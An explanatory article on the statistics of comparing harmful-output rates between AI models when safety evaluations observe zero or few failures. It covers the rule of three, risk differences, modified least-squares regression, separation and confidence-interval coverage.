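# Shrinkage estimation of failure-rate differences between AI models when evaluations observe zero or few failures

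## Comparing two models when one shows no failures

Shrinkage estimation is a family of statistical methods that pull an estimate toward a reference value, often zero, which adds some systematic error but reduces random error. Statisticians use it when they have little data, as is often the case in safety evaluations of language models. In a typical evaluation, a developer or outside tester sends a model a few hundred harmful requests, and a person or classifier marks each output as harmful or not. Often the tester also wants to know how much safer one model is than another. When both models rarely produce harmful outputs, the tester may have to estimate the difference from a handful of harmful outputs by one model and none by the other.

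A *failure* here is an output that the grader marks as harmful. The *failure rate* is the probability that a model's output is a failure under the evaluation's prompts, settings and grader. It is a probability because language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this variation by running each prompt repeatedly. The tester observes the share of failures in a finite set of outputs, not the failure rate itself. An *arm*, a term from clinical trials, is all the graded outputs of one of the two models, and a *zero-failure arm* is an arm with no observed failures.

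### How often evaluations end near zero

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports how the company's models responded to 300 election-related requests that violate its usage policy. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation), Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them, which is consistent with one failure. Four other Claude models scored 100%. The card gives a margin of ±0.66 percentage points for the 99.67% but no margin for the perfect scores. The printed margin extends to an impossible 100.33%, and omitting the other margins makes the perfect scores look more certain than 300 requests can justify.

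The child-safety results in the same card are similar, with three models at 100%, one at 99.95% and one at 99.90%. In another test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with the model's safeguards on. The attacker extracted useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for two of 100 dual-use ones.

Scores on public benchmarks also reach the maximum. HELM Safety is a Stanford leaderboard that scores many models on the same safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both had the maximum score of 1.00 on its SimpleSafetyTests component in November 2025. That component has only 100 items, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists it as saturated, meaning too many models score near the top for the test to tell them apart. A reported 1.00 does not quite prove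 zero failures, because the leaderboard rounds its figures and the scores include the judges' intermediate ratings.

Many safety tests still produce plenty of failures. On Anthropic's broader set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, harmless rates without a system prompt ranged from 94.67% to 97.09%. On HarmBench, another HELM Safety component, the Future of Life Institute listed scores from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. When each model has dozens of failures, the ordinary methods for comparing two proportions work well enough. Problems arise only when a model has few or no failures, which is also the kind of result developers most like to report.

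### What a zero does to the three usual comparisons

Two invented data sets will serve as running examples.

- **Example 1.** Model A has 0 failures in 500 outputs and model B has 4 in 500.
- **Example 2.** Model A has 0 failures in 100 outputs and model B has 10 in 1,000.

In both, the outputs are independent (one failure doesn't change the probability of another) and the grader makes no mistakes. Real evaluations break both assumptions, but we keep them until the section on repeated prompts and grading errors.

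There are three common ways to compare two failure rates. The *risk difference* is one rate minus the other, here B's minus A's. The *risk ratio* is one rate divided by the other. The *odds ratio* is one model's odds of failure divided by the other's, where the odds are failures divided by non-failures. The table gives all three for Example 1, for a version in which A has two failures, and for a version in which neither model has any.

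| Measure | A: 2 of 500, B: 4 of 500 | A: 0 of 500, B: 4 of 500 (Example 1) | A: 0 of 500, B: 0 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, B − A | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 0 |
| Risk ratio, B ÷ A | 2.00 | infinite | undefined |
| Risk ratio, A ÷ B | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| Odds ratio, B ÷ A | 2.01 | infinite | undefined |
| Odds ratio, A ÷ B | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

The entries implying that B is infinitely more dangerous than A, or that A can never fail, are artefacts of having an observed zero in the numerator or denominator. Zeros also cause trouble in regression software, because logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, uses the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is a case of *separation*, in which a variable predicts the outcome perfectly for some or all observations. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BOLD* covers a 994-item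 test of toxic text. The lab fitted a logistic model to the results to give each language model an ability score. Ten of the 42 language models had the same result on every item, so their scores have no finite value and appear at the edge of the chart.

The risk difference stays finite in every column. It is also easy to interpret. A difference of 0.8 percentage points means eight extra failures per thousand outputs, whereas a risk ratio of 2 could describe two failures in a hundred against one, or two in a million against one. However, the risk difference doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Example 1 would give the same 0.8 points if the counts were 0 and 4,000 in 500,000 outputs each, which would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. With four failures in total, a tester needs to know how far off the estimate could be.

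### What zero failures in n outputs shows

Suppose a model's true failure rate is *p*. Each output is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean arm is quite likely when *p* is small and nearly impossible when *p* is large. To find an upper bound, look for the value of *p* at which a clean arm would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

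(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced it to medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons were tempted to call a technique safe when no patient had yet been harmed. The bound for model A is 3/500, or 0.6%, in Example 1 and 3/100, or 3%, in Example 2. The four Claude models with perfect scores on 300 election requests each get a bound of 1%, which is three times the observed failure rate of the model that failed once.

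The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, as a statistics note from the University of York explains. That limit is about 3.7/*n*, which is 0.74% for A in Example 1 and 3.6% in Example 2. People who quote "the 95% limit" for an evaluation with no failures do not always say which they mean.

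Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI benchmarks. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a known failure rate would pass all 520 prompts. The probability is 0.5% at a true failure rate of 1%, 59.4% at 0.1%, and 94.9% at 0.01%. Observing no failures on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

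Model A's upper bound should not be compared with model B's observed rate, because the first is deliberately pessimistic and the second is a central estimate. In Example 2, this comparison would put A at 3% and B at 1%, making A look worse even though it had no failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this problem in medicine, where decision makers who use the rule of three to compare treatments may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments.

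It makes more sense to ask how surprising the data would be if the two models were equally safe. In Example 2, suppose both fail 1% of the time. A would still produce no failures in 100 outputs in 37% of evaluations, so the observed difference of one percentage point is very weak evidence that A is safer. The evidence in Example 1 is stronger, but few statisticians would consider it more than suggestive. If A and B had the same failure rate, the four failures would be scattered at random over 1,000 outputs, and all four would land in B's half about 6% of the time. (All four would land in the same half, either A's or B's, about 12% of the time.)

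Larger samples would help, but detecting a small difference can take thousands of prompts per model. Kaur considers two models, one that fails 1% of the time and another that fails half as often. An evaluation with 520 prompts per model would detect the difference in only 22.6% of attempts. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test, while the largest of the eight suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to set an upper bound on one model's failure rate but far too small to compare two models.

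### Bias, variance, coverage and the case for shrinkage

If the tester repeated the evaluation thousands of times with fresh outputs, the estimated risk difference would vary from run to run. The *bias* is the gap between the average estimate and the true difference. The *variance* measures how widely the estimates spread around their average, and the *standard error* is its square root, which is in the same units as the estimate. The plain difference between two observed proportions has no bias, but its variance is a problem in small evaluations with rare failures.

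For independent arms the variances of the two proportions add up. With true rates *p* for A and *q* for B, and *n* and *m* outputs, the variance of the estimated difference is

*V* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*

If the true failure rates were 0.4% and 0.8%, the difference would be 0.4 percentage points. With 500 outputs per model, the standard error of the estimated difference would be 0.49 points, so even an unbiased estimate would typically be off by more than the true difference.

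In practice, a tester does not know *p* and *q* and has to use the observed proportions instead. For an arm with no failures, the estimated variance is then zero, as if 500 outputs without a failure had proved that the failure rate is exactly zero. An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the true value over repeated evaluations, and a good 95% interval has coverage of about 95%. For a single model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 61% of evaluations with 500 outputs would find no failures. An interval built from the estimated standard error would then run from zero to zero and miss the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of at most about 39%.

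Shrinkage goes after the variance. The crudest version multiplies the estimated difference by a number *c* between 0 and 1. If the true difference is *d*, this adds a bias of (*c* − 1)*d* but cuts the variance from *V* to *c*²*V*. Statisticians often judge the trade by the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance:

(1 − *c*)²*d*² + *c*²*V*

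With the true rates of 0.4% and 0.8%, halving every estimate of the difference lowers the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 0.49 percentage points to 0.32, even though the halved estimate averages 0.2 points when the true difference is 0.4. If B's true rate is instead 2.4%, the true difference is 2 points, and halving raises the typical error from 0.74 points to 1.07.

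The best multiplier is *d*²/(*d*² + *V*), about 0.40 in the case with the small difference and 0.88 in the case with the large one. The formula contains *d*, which is what the tester is trying to estimate, so any practical method has to guess the right amount of shrinkage from the data, and in Example 1 the data contain only four failures. Shrinking a risk difference toward zero also makes the two models look closer to equally safe. If B is the new release and A the model it replaces, too much shrinkage would hide a real deterioration. A smaller typical error does not guarantee good coverage either, because a short interval can still miss the true difference.

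Penalised regression is a more systematic way to shrink the estimated difference. It fits a statistical model to the data while penalising large coefficients, so when the coefficient of interest is the risk difference, the penalty pulls that difference toward zero. Epidemiologists have a regression method that estimates risk differences directly, and it has penalised versions. Can such a regression reliably estimate the difference between two AI models when one of them has not failed, with a 95% interval that contains the true difference about 95% of the time?

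## Modified least-squares regression and the effect of a zero-failure arm

Modified least-squares regression fits an ordinary linear regression to an outcome that equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a harmless output. It pairs the estimated risk difference with a robust standard error, which does not assume that every output has the same variance. Textbooks usually teach linear regression for measurements such as weight or temperature, but epidemiologists turned to it for 0/1 outcomes because the correct model often failed to produce an estimate.

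### Why epidemiologists left binomial regression

The correct model is binomial regression with an *identity link*. A link is the function that connects the failure rate to the model's coefficients, and the identity link leaves the rate as it is:

μ = β₀ + β₁*x*

Here μ is the failure rate, and *x* is 0 for model A's outputs and 1 for model B's, so β₀ is A's failure rate and β₁ is the risk difference, B minus A. A tester can add terms for covariates, such as the prompt's harm category. Software then searches for the *maximum likelihood* estimates, the coefficients that make the observed data most probable.

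A straight line can go below 0 or above 1, outside the range of possible probabilities. If a step of the search takes a fitted rate outside that range, the model no longer makes sense for that output, and the software may stop without an answer. Statisticians call this a failure to *converge*.

Binomial regression often fails, even in large data sets. Cheung (2007), in *A modified least-squares regression approach to the estimation of risk difference*, analysed a patient survey in which it failed for four of five outcomes. Kitano and Noma (2024), in *Ridge, lasso, and elastic-net estimations of the modified Poisson and least-squares regressions*, could not fit it to either of their two data sets, one of which had 3,642 people. Noma (2024), in *修正ポアソン回帰・修正最小二乗回帰による2値アウトカムデータの多変量解析*, a set of Japanese teaching slides, reports the same failure in a study of 2,982 breast cancer patients.

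The problem gets worse as rates approach 0% or 100%. Mukaka, White and colleagues (2016), in *Model choices to obtain adjusted risk difference estimates*, simulated malaria drug trials with three covariates, using 5,000 data sets per scenario. Binomial regression converged in 95% of data sets when the two drugs cured 85% and 60% of patients, in 71% when they cured 90% and 95%, and in 40% when they cured 98% and 95%. The last pair corresponds to failure rates of 2% and 5%, still higher than in either of our examples. Even when binomial regression converged, its estimates were biased, averaging 3.6 percentage points in the last scenario, where the true difference was 3. One likely reason is that the data sets on which it converges are not a random sample of all data sets. Least squares converged every time and showed no bias.

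### What Zou and Cheung proposed

Zou (2004), in *A Modified Poisson Regression Approach to Prospective Studies with Binary Data*, dealt with the risk ratio. The proposal was to fit Poisson regression, a model for counts, to the 0/1 outcome with a *log link*:

log μ = β₀ + β₁*x*

The risk ratio is then exp(β₁). A Poisson count can be 2 or 3, which a 0/1 outcome cannot, so the model assumes too much variance. Zou corrected this with the robust variance, which uses the squared gaps between the outcomes and their fitted rates. Suppose A has *a* failures in *n* outputs and B has *b* in *m*. The correction changes the estimated variance of the log risk ratio from 1/*a* + 1/*b* to

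1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*

Zou tested the method on simulated studies of 100, 200 and 500 people, with 1,000 data sets per setting. The 95% intervals contained the true risk ratio between 94.4% and 96.5% of the time. But the risks in these simulations ranged from 20% to 90%, far above the rates in a typical safety evaluation. If A has no failures, the term 1/*a* is infinite.

Cheung did the same for the risk difference, replacing Poisson regression with ordinary least squares and keeping a robust standard error. He compared four versions of that standard error and recommended a small-sample version for studies of about 200 people or fewer. His simulations also covered settings far from rare failures. They used samples of up to 500 people and true differences between 0 and 30 percentage points, according to Sato, Kawazoe and colleagues (2025) in *Estimation of the adjusted risk difference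 for very rare events*.

### The slope is a subtraction

Both methods find their coefficients by solving one equation, a sum over all outputs *i*:

Σ *D*ᵢ′ *V*ᵢ⁻¹ (*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ) = 0

*Y*ᵢ is the outcome, 0 or 1, and μᵢ is the fitted failure rate, so the bracketed term is the error for output *i*. *D*ᵢ measures how much the fitted rate changes when each coefficient changes. *V*ᵢ is the variance the model assumes for the outcome, and dividing by it gives less weight to noisier outputs.

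Least squares sets *V*ᵢ = 1 for every output. With a single model indicator, *D*ᵢ is the pair (1, *x*ᵢ), so the equation splits into two:

Σ (*Y*ᵢ − β₀ − β₁*x*ᵢ) = 0

Σ *x*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ − β₀ − β₁*x*ᵢ) = 0

Since *x*ᵢ is 0 for all of A's outputs, only B's outputs count in the second equation. It becomes *b* − *m*(β₀ + β₁) = 0, which makes B's fitted rate β₀ + β₁ equal to *b*/*m*. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *a* − *n*β₀ = 0, so A's fitted rate β₀ is *a*/*n*. Therefore

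β₁ = *b*/*m* − *a*/*n*

In a plain comparison of two models, the slope is exactly the difference between their observed failure rates. It is 0.8 percentage points in Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500) and 1 point in Example 2 (0 in 100 against 10 in 1,000). The regression becomes useful when the tester wants to add covariates or a penalty.

The equation also explains why binomial regression with an identity link breaks down on a zero-failure arm. That model uses the correct variance, *V*ᵢ = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ). If A has no failures and a fitted rate of μ, its outputs contribute

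*n*(0 − μ) / [μ(1 − μ)] = −*n*/(1 − μ)

A solution would require this to be zero, and it never is. The fit keeps improving as A's rate falls toward zero, and under the formula it would keep improving below zero, where the rate is no longer a probability. Least squares avoids the problem because it never divides by the variance.

Using the wrong variance makes the estimator less precise once the regression includes covariates. Kitano and Noma correctly say that the estimator is not efficient, meaning that a better-weighted one would vary less. Noma and Gosho (2025), in *Accurate inference methods based on the estimating equation theory*, call it the most precise unbiased estimator, citing the Gauss–Markov theorem, but that theorem assumes equal variances, and 0/1 outcomes with different failure rates have different variances. The weighting makes no difference in a plain comparison of two AI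 models, because any sensible weighting gives back the observed rates.

### Three links, one zero

Logistic regression and modified Poisson regression solve the same pair of equations as least squares, with their own formulas for μ. In a plain two-model comparison, the equations therefore require the same fitted rates, *a*/*n* and *b*/*m*, in all three methods. Least squares estimates A's rate directly, modified Poisson regression estimates its logarithm, and logistic regression estimates the logarithm of its odds. An observed rate of zero is therefore a problem only on the two logarithmic scales, where it has no finite value.

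The table shows what this does to logistic regression in Example 1. The intercept (A's log-odds of failure) decreases from row to row, while B's fitted rate stays at the observed 0.8%.

| Intercept | A's fitted failure rate | Probability of 500 harmless outputs from A | Odds ratio, B ÷ A | Risk difference, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67% | 3.5% | 1.2 | 0.13 points |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 97.8% | 178 | 0.795 points |
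| −15 | 0.00003% | 99.98% | about 26,000 | 0.800 points |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 99.9999% | about 3.9 million | 0.800 points |

Lowering the intercept always makes A's zero failures slightly more probable, so there is no best intercept. MedUni Vienna's *Firth correction* describes the same pattern, in which the likelihood converges while at least one coefficient diverges to infinity. Ogawa and Tomo (2023), in *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models*, state that under separation the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, but David Firth's penalised version does. Software that stops after a fixed number of iterations can report any of these odds ratios, depending on where it stops.

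The last column settles at 0.8 points almost immediately. A tester who converts the fitted logistic rates into a risk difference will get nearly the same answer as least squares gives.

Modified Poisson regression can fail under separation, despite its reputation for always producing an answer. In *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios*, it failed on exactly the same data sets as logistic regression, and the researchers considered separation the main cause. With 2,500 people and an outcome in 1% of them, about 25 events, all three approaches in the study were biased and gave inaccurate intervals. Noma tells clinical researchers that errors with modified Poisson regression are almost unheard of, which is reasonable advice for outcomes like the breast cancer relapses, which affected 40% of patients, but wrong under separation.

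Sato and colleagues give a real example that closely resembles Example 1. They compared complications in two groups of 678 children, one vaccinated against tuberculosis and one not. One group had four complications and the other had none. (Their table puts the four among the vaccinated children, but their text says the vaccinated children had none.) Least squares gave a difference of 0.59 percentage points, and adjusting for sex barely changed it.

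### Does a zero-failure arm bias the risk difference?

Kitano and Noma add penalties partly because, they say, both modified regressions have "numerical instability and possible biases" in small samples or under separation. They ran no simulation that could measure bias. They applied the methods to two real data sets, whose true risk differences are unknown, and found that the penalised estimates were generally closer to zero. The penalties would have this effect whether or not the unpenalised estimates were biased.

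Uno, Noma and Gosho (2024), in *Firth-type penalized methods of the modified Poisson and least-squares regression analyses*, simulated small and sparse data and found that modified Poisson regression gave seriously biased estimates, while least squares gave unbiased ones. (Noma is an author of both papers.) They proposed Firth-type corrections for both regressions, which made estimates of the risk ratio more accurate and more stable. They also found that the usual robust variance is biased for both methods in small and moderate samples, and proposed an improved one. For the risk difference, the improved variance matters more than the Firth-type correction, because the least-squares coefficient was already unbiased.

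When the AI model is the only covariate, the slope in modified least-squares regression is the difference between the two observed failure proportions. With true rates *p* for A and *q* for B, it averages exactly *q* − *p*, however rare the failures are. With more covariates, the coefficients are still unbiased at any sample size if the true failure rate is a sum of the regression's terms, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the covariates. Modified Poisson regression has no such guarantee, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. In Zou's simulations of that method with a true risk ratio of 3, the estimated ratio was about 10% too high on average in one setting with 100 people, and less than 2% too high with 500.

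Several simulations have checked the result for least squares in sparse data:

- **Noma and Gosho** ran 5,000 simulations in each of 108 scenarios, with 20 to 100 people and event rates of 20% or 40%. In the smallest scenarios only about two people had the exposure of interest, so an exposed group without events must have been common. They found no bias in the least-squares estimates, although the standard intervals were too narrow.
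- **Hagiwara, Fukuda and Matsuyama (2018), in *The number of events per confounder for valid estimation of risk difference***, simulated 864 scenarios with overall risks from 0.5% to 40%. They varied the number of confounders (covariates that can distort the comparison) from 2 to 20, and the number of events per confounder from 2 to 12. The estimated risk difference was unbiased throughout.
- **Sato and colleagues** simulated vaccine safety studies of 1,000 to 100,000 people in which an unvaccinated person's risk was one divided by the sample size. When about half the people had the vaccine, roughly 60% to 80% of the data sets had a zero somewhere in the two-by-two table. The bias was small in every scenario.

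The third study is the closest to a safety evaluation, but Sato and colleagues left out data sets with no events because the robust variance does not work on them. The estimated difference in those data sets is zero, so leaving them out raises the average estimate. Suppose a study has 1,000 people, half of them vaccinated, and the vaccine doubles the risk from 1 to 2 in 1,000. About 22% of such studies would have no events, and the rest would overstate the difference by about 29% on average. That is only 0.03 percentage points, which is easy to miss on a chart.

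In the 864-scenario study, the interval was reliable when the expected number of events was above five in both the exposed and the unexposed group, regardless of the number of events per confounder. Hagiwara (2017) reports the same condition in *交絡変数の数に比してイベントが少ない二値アウトカムデータでのリスク差の推定*, a summary for a reading group at the University of Tokyo, and describes real data on prenatal care where binomial regression did not converge but least squares gave plausible estimates. An evaluation with a zero-failure arm almost certainly does not meet this condition, because if A's expected number of failures were five, the chance of observing none would be about 0.7%.

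### Right on average, wrong when A is clean

I think the worry about bias has some basis, but it concerns a different average. "Unbiased" describes the average over all the evaluations a tester might run, including those in which A fails once or twice. Someone who has seen no failures from A may care more about the average over evaluations in which A also had none.

Among those evaluations, A's observed rate is always zero, while B's still averages *q*. The estimated difference, B minus A, therefore averages *q*, which overstates the true difference, *q* − *p*, by A's true failure rate, *p*. The evaluations in which A does fail understate the difference on average, which offsets this error. The table gives some cases with 500 outputs per model.

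| True rates, A and B | True difference | Chance that A has no failures | Average estimate when A has none | Average estimate when A has some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.4 points | 61% | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.4% and 0.8% | 0.4 points | 13% | 0.8 points | 0.34 points |
| 0.4% and 0.4% | 0 | 13% | 0.4 points | −0.06 points |
| 0.8% and 0.4% | −0.4 points | 1.8% | 0.4 points | −0.41 points |

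In the second row, when A has no failures, the estimate is on average twice the true difference. In the third row, the models are equally safe, but B looks worse. In the last row, A is more dangerous, but the average estimate still makes A look safer, though A rarely has zero failures in that case.

This reconciles the two papers, at least for the plain comparison. Uno and colleagues are right that least squares is unbiased over repeated evaluations. Kitano and Noma's "possible biases" are also real if the two mean bias averaged over only the data sets with separation, though they don't say so.

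Which average matters depends on how the result reached the reader. A tester who commits to publishing every comparison can rely on the errors cancelling out. If a developer publishes mostly the comparisons in which its own model had no failures, they don't cancel, and readers will see differences that are too large. (One could go further and condition on B's four failures as well. The estimate would then be a fixed 0.8 points with nothing left to average over, and the tester would need a prior distribution for the true rates.)

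The overstatement is hard to correct because it equals the true failure rate of the zero-failure arm, which is hard to estimate when no failures are observed. In Example 1, the rule of three puts A's failure rate anywhere up to 0.6%, so the estimate of 0.8 points could be too high by anything from zero to three quarters of its value. Shrinking the estimate toward zero moves it in the right direction, but the right amount varies a lot. Removing the overstatement would require multiplying the estimate by 0.8 in the first row of the table, by 0.5 in the second and by 0 in the third. Data from a zero-failure arm cannot distinguish these cases well.

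### What happens when the model includes harm categories

Testers often want to adjust for the kind of prompt, since one model may have received more of the difficult ones. They usually do this by adding a 0/1 variable for each harm category except a reference category. This makes separation more likely, because even a model with several failures will have none in most categories. Kitano and Noma had this problem with their transplant data. They could not estimate unpenalised risk ratios for four diagnoses, because each had only one patient and none of those patients had the outcome.

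Suppose the 500 prompts in Example 1 fall into five categories of 100, and both models answer all of them. Three of B's failures involve cyberattacks and one involves weapons. In a logistic or modified Poisson model, the coefficients for A and for the three categories without failures diverge to infinity, because neither A nor those categories have any failures. Least squares gives finite estimates, but some of them are odd.

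| Category | Observed failures, A and B | Fitted rate, A | Fitted rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0 and 3 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Weapons | 0 and 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Each of the other three | 0 and 0 | −0.4% | 0.4% |

A has a fitted failure rate of 1.1% on cyberattacks, where it never failed, and negative fitted rates in three other categories. This happens because the regression assumes the same difference between A and B in every category, so it fits a gap of 0.8 points even where neither model failed.

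The category coefficients are also unstable. When the reference category has no failures, the coefficient for weapons is 0.5 points, and all of it comes from one failure. A second failure would double it.

These problems do not affect the estimated risk difference in this example, which is still exactly 0.8 points after adjustment. Mukaka and colleagues argue that negative fitted rates matter less if the tester only wants the difference. When both models answer the same prompts equally often, adjusting for prompt characteristics in a model of this form cannot change the least-squares estimate of the difference, because the two arms already have the same mix of prompts. Many AI evaluations work this way, unlike most epidemiological studies, where researchers cannot choose who is exposed.

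Adjustment does change the estimate when the two models' prompts differ, and then the assumption of a constant difference matters. Suppose that in Example 2, 80 of A's 100 prompts concern cyberattacks and 20 concern fraud. B has 200 prompts on cyberattacks, with eight failures, and 800 on fraud, with two. B's observed failure rate exceeds A's by 4 points on cyberattacks and by 0.25 points on fraud. Least squares averages these two differences, giving each category the weight *n*ₖ*m*ₖ/(*n*ₖ + *m*ₖ), where *n*ₖ and *m*ₖ are the numbers of A's and B's prompts in that category. The weights are about 57 for cyberattacks and 20 for fraud, so the adjusted difference is 3.0 points, three times the unadjusted one.

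The adjustment is useful because it accounts for A's harder test, but 3.0 points is not the difference for any obvious population of prompts. The average difference would be 1.0 points with B's mix of prompts and 3.25 with A's. Sato and colleagues warn in the context of medical studies that if the difference varies between groups, it is unclear which population the coefficient describes. A tester who knows the mix of prompts the models will receive in use would do better to calculate the difference in each category and average the differences, weighted by that mix.

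## Why the standard confidence interval fails, and repairs without shrinkage

The least-squares estimate of the risk difference stays unbiased when failures are rare, but its standard error becomes unreliable. The usual 95% interval, the *Wald interval*, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. When model A has no failures, the robust variance includes no uncertainty about A's failure rate, so the interval can be far too narrow.

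### A zero-failure arm adds nothing to the variance

The estimated difference is a weighted sum of outcomes. Each of B's *m* outputs has weight 1/*m*, and each of A's *n* outputs has weight −1/*n*. The robust variance multiplies each squared weight by the squared residual (the gap between the outcome and the fitted rate) and adds up the results. If A has *a* failures and an observed rate of *p̂* = *a*/*n*, its failures have a residual of 1 − *p̂* and its harmless outputs have −*p̂*. A's squared residuals therefore add up to

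*a*(1 − *p̂*)² + (*n* − *a*)*p̂*² = *n* *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)

Multiplying by the squared weight 1/*n*² gives A's share of the variance. B's share has the same form, with its observed rate *q̂*, so the total is

*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *q̂*(1 − *q̂*)/*m*

If A has no failures, all its residuals are zero and the first term disappears.

The standard small-sample corrections cannot restore A's contribution to the variance, because they only rescale A's squared residuals, which are all zero. HC1 multiplies the basic robust variance, HC0, by *N*/(*N* − *k*), where *N* is the number of outputs and *k* the number of coefficients. HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 − *h*, and HC3 divides it by (1 − *h*)², where *h* is the output's leverage, a measure of its influence on the fit. Sato and colleagues recommend HC3 at every sample size, but in Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500), it widens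 the Wald interval by 0.2%.

In a plain two-model comparison, HC2 is an exactly unbiased estimate of the variance. It is right on average because it is too high in some evaluations where A does fail, which is no help to a tester whose A arm is clean. The manual for rqlm, an R package for the modified regressions, describes a newer unbiased estimator that solves for a separate variance for every output (Noma (2026), in *Modified Poisson Regression for Binary Outcome and Related Methods*). In a plain comparison, it gives the same answer as HC2. The package's default is a correction by Morel, Bokossa and Neerchal, which adds a small multiple of the variance the model would have under its own assumptions. A zero-failure arm then contributes something, but the amount depends on the sample size and the model, not on evidence about A. (The Wald intervals below use HC0.)

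Adding harm categories hardly changes this. In the earlier five-category version of Example 1, A's fitted rates are nonzero, so its residuals are too, but they still supply only about 0.4% of the total variance.

### Four failures are enough to exclude zero

When A has no failures and B has *b*, the estimated difference is *b*/*m* and its standard error is close to √*b*/*m*. Their ratio, the *z* statistic, is therefore about √*b*, however many outputs A produced. The Wald interval excludes zero once B has four failures, even if A produced only five outputs.

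In Example 2 (0 in 100 against 10 in 1,000), *z* is 3.2 and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. This interval appears to show that A is safer, even though A would have no failures 37% of the time if it shared B's 1% failure rate.

A *score test* gives a more sensible answer because it calculates the variance as if the hypothesis under test were true. To test for no difference, it gives both models the pooled failure rate, 10/1,100 or 0.91%. The standard error is then

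√[0.0091 × 0.9909 × (1/100 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 1.0 percentage point

so *z* is about 1. Most of this standard error comes from A's small arm, which the Wald interval ignores.

Suppose both models have a true failure rate of 1%. B then almost always has at least four failures, so the Wald interval wrongly excludes zero nearly every time A has none. This happens in about 36% of evaluations, so coverage is about 64%. The score test would wrongly reject equality in about 4% of evaluations.

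In Example 1 the Wald and pooled tests agree, both giving *z* of about 2.0 and a *p*-value of about 0.045. When failures are rare and A has none, the pooled variance is about *m*/*n* times the Wald variance, so the two are nearly equal here because the arms are the same size. Fisher's exact test gives 0.12, the chance (calculated earlier) that four randomly scattered failures all land in the same arm. With equal arms and no failures in A, B would need six failures for Fisher's test to give a *p*-value below 0.05.

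The Wald interval can fail even when both models have the same sample size. Suppose A never fails, B fails once in 500 outputs on average, and the tester collects 500 outputs from each. In 37% of evaluations, neither model fails. The interval is then a single point at zero, which misses the true difference of 0.2 percentage points, so coverage is about 63%.

### Recalculating the variance for each possible difference

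To deal with the small-sample bias that Uno and colleagues found in the robust variance, Noma and Gosho extend the score test to modified least-squares regression. Their *quasi-score interval* contains every risk difference that the test does not reject. To test a difference *d*, the software takes four steps:

1. It fixes the coefficient for the AI model at *d* and refits the other coefficients by least squares. In a plain comparison, A's fitted rate becomes (*a* + *b* − *md*)/(*n* + *m*), and B's is *d* higher.
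2. It adds up the errors (outcome minus fitted rate) in the equation for each coefficient. Large sums mean that *d* fits badly.
3. It calculates the variance of these sums, giving an output with fitted rate μ a variance of μ(1 − μ). If a fitted rate is below 0 or above 1, it uses 0 or 1 here.
4. It combines the sums and their variance into one statistic and keeps *d* if the statistic is at most 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. This is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

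The software then searches for the smallest and largest values of *d* that pass. In Example 2, testing *d* = 0 gives A a fitted rate of 0.91% instead of zero, and the result is the score test above.

The cut-off of 3.84 is an approximation, and Noma and Gosho also offer a *parametric bootstrap* to replace it. The software keeps the original covariates and simulates at least 1,000 new sets of outcomes from the fitted rates under *d*. It then calculates the statistic for each set and uses the 95th percentile as the cut-off.

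The bootstrap matters more for rare failures than their simulations suggest. The 3.84 cut-off is right only if outcomes in the two arms have similar variances. With equal arms and variances *v*ᴀ and *v*ʙ, the statistic at the true difference is too large on average by a factor of

(*v*ᴀ + *v*ʙ)²/(4*v*ᴀ*v*ʙ)

For true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, the factor is 2.5, and a nominal 95% interval has about 78% coverage even in very large evaluations. Noma and Gosho's simulations use event rates of 20% and 40%, where the variances are similar and the problem is barely noticeable. The bootstrap corrects for this problem because the simulated statistics are too large by the same factor.

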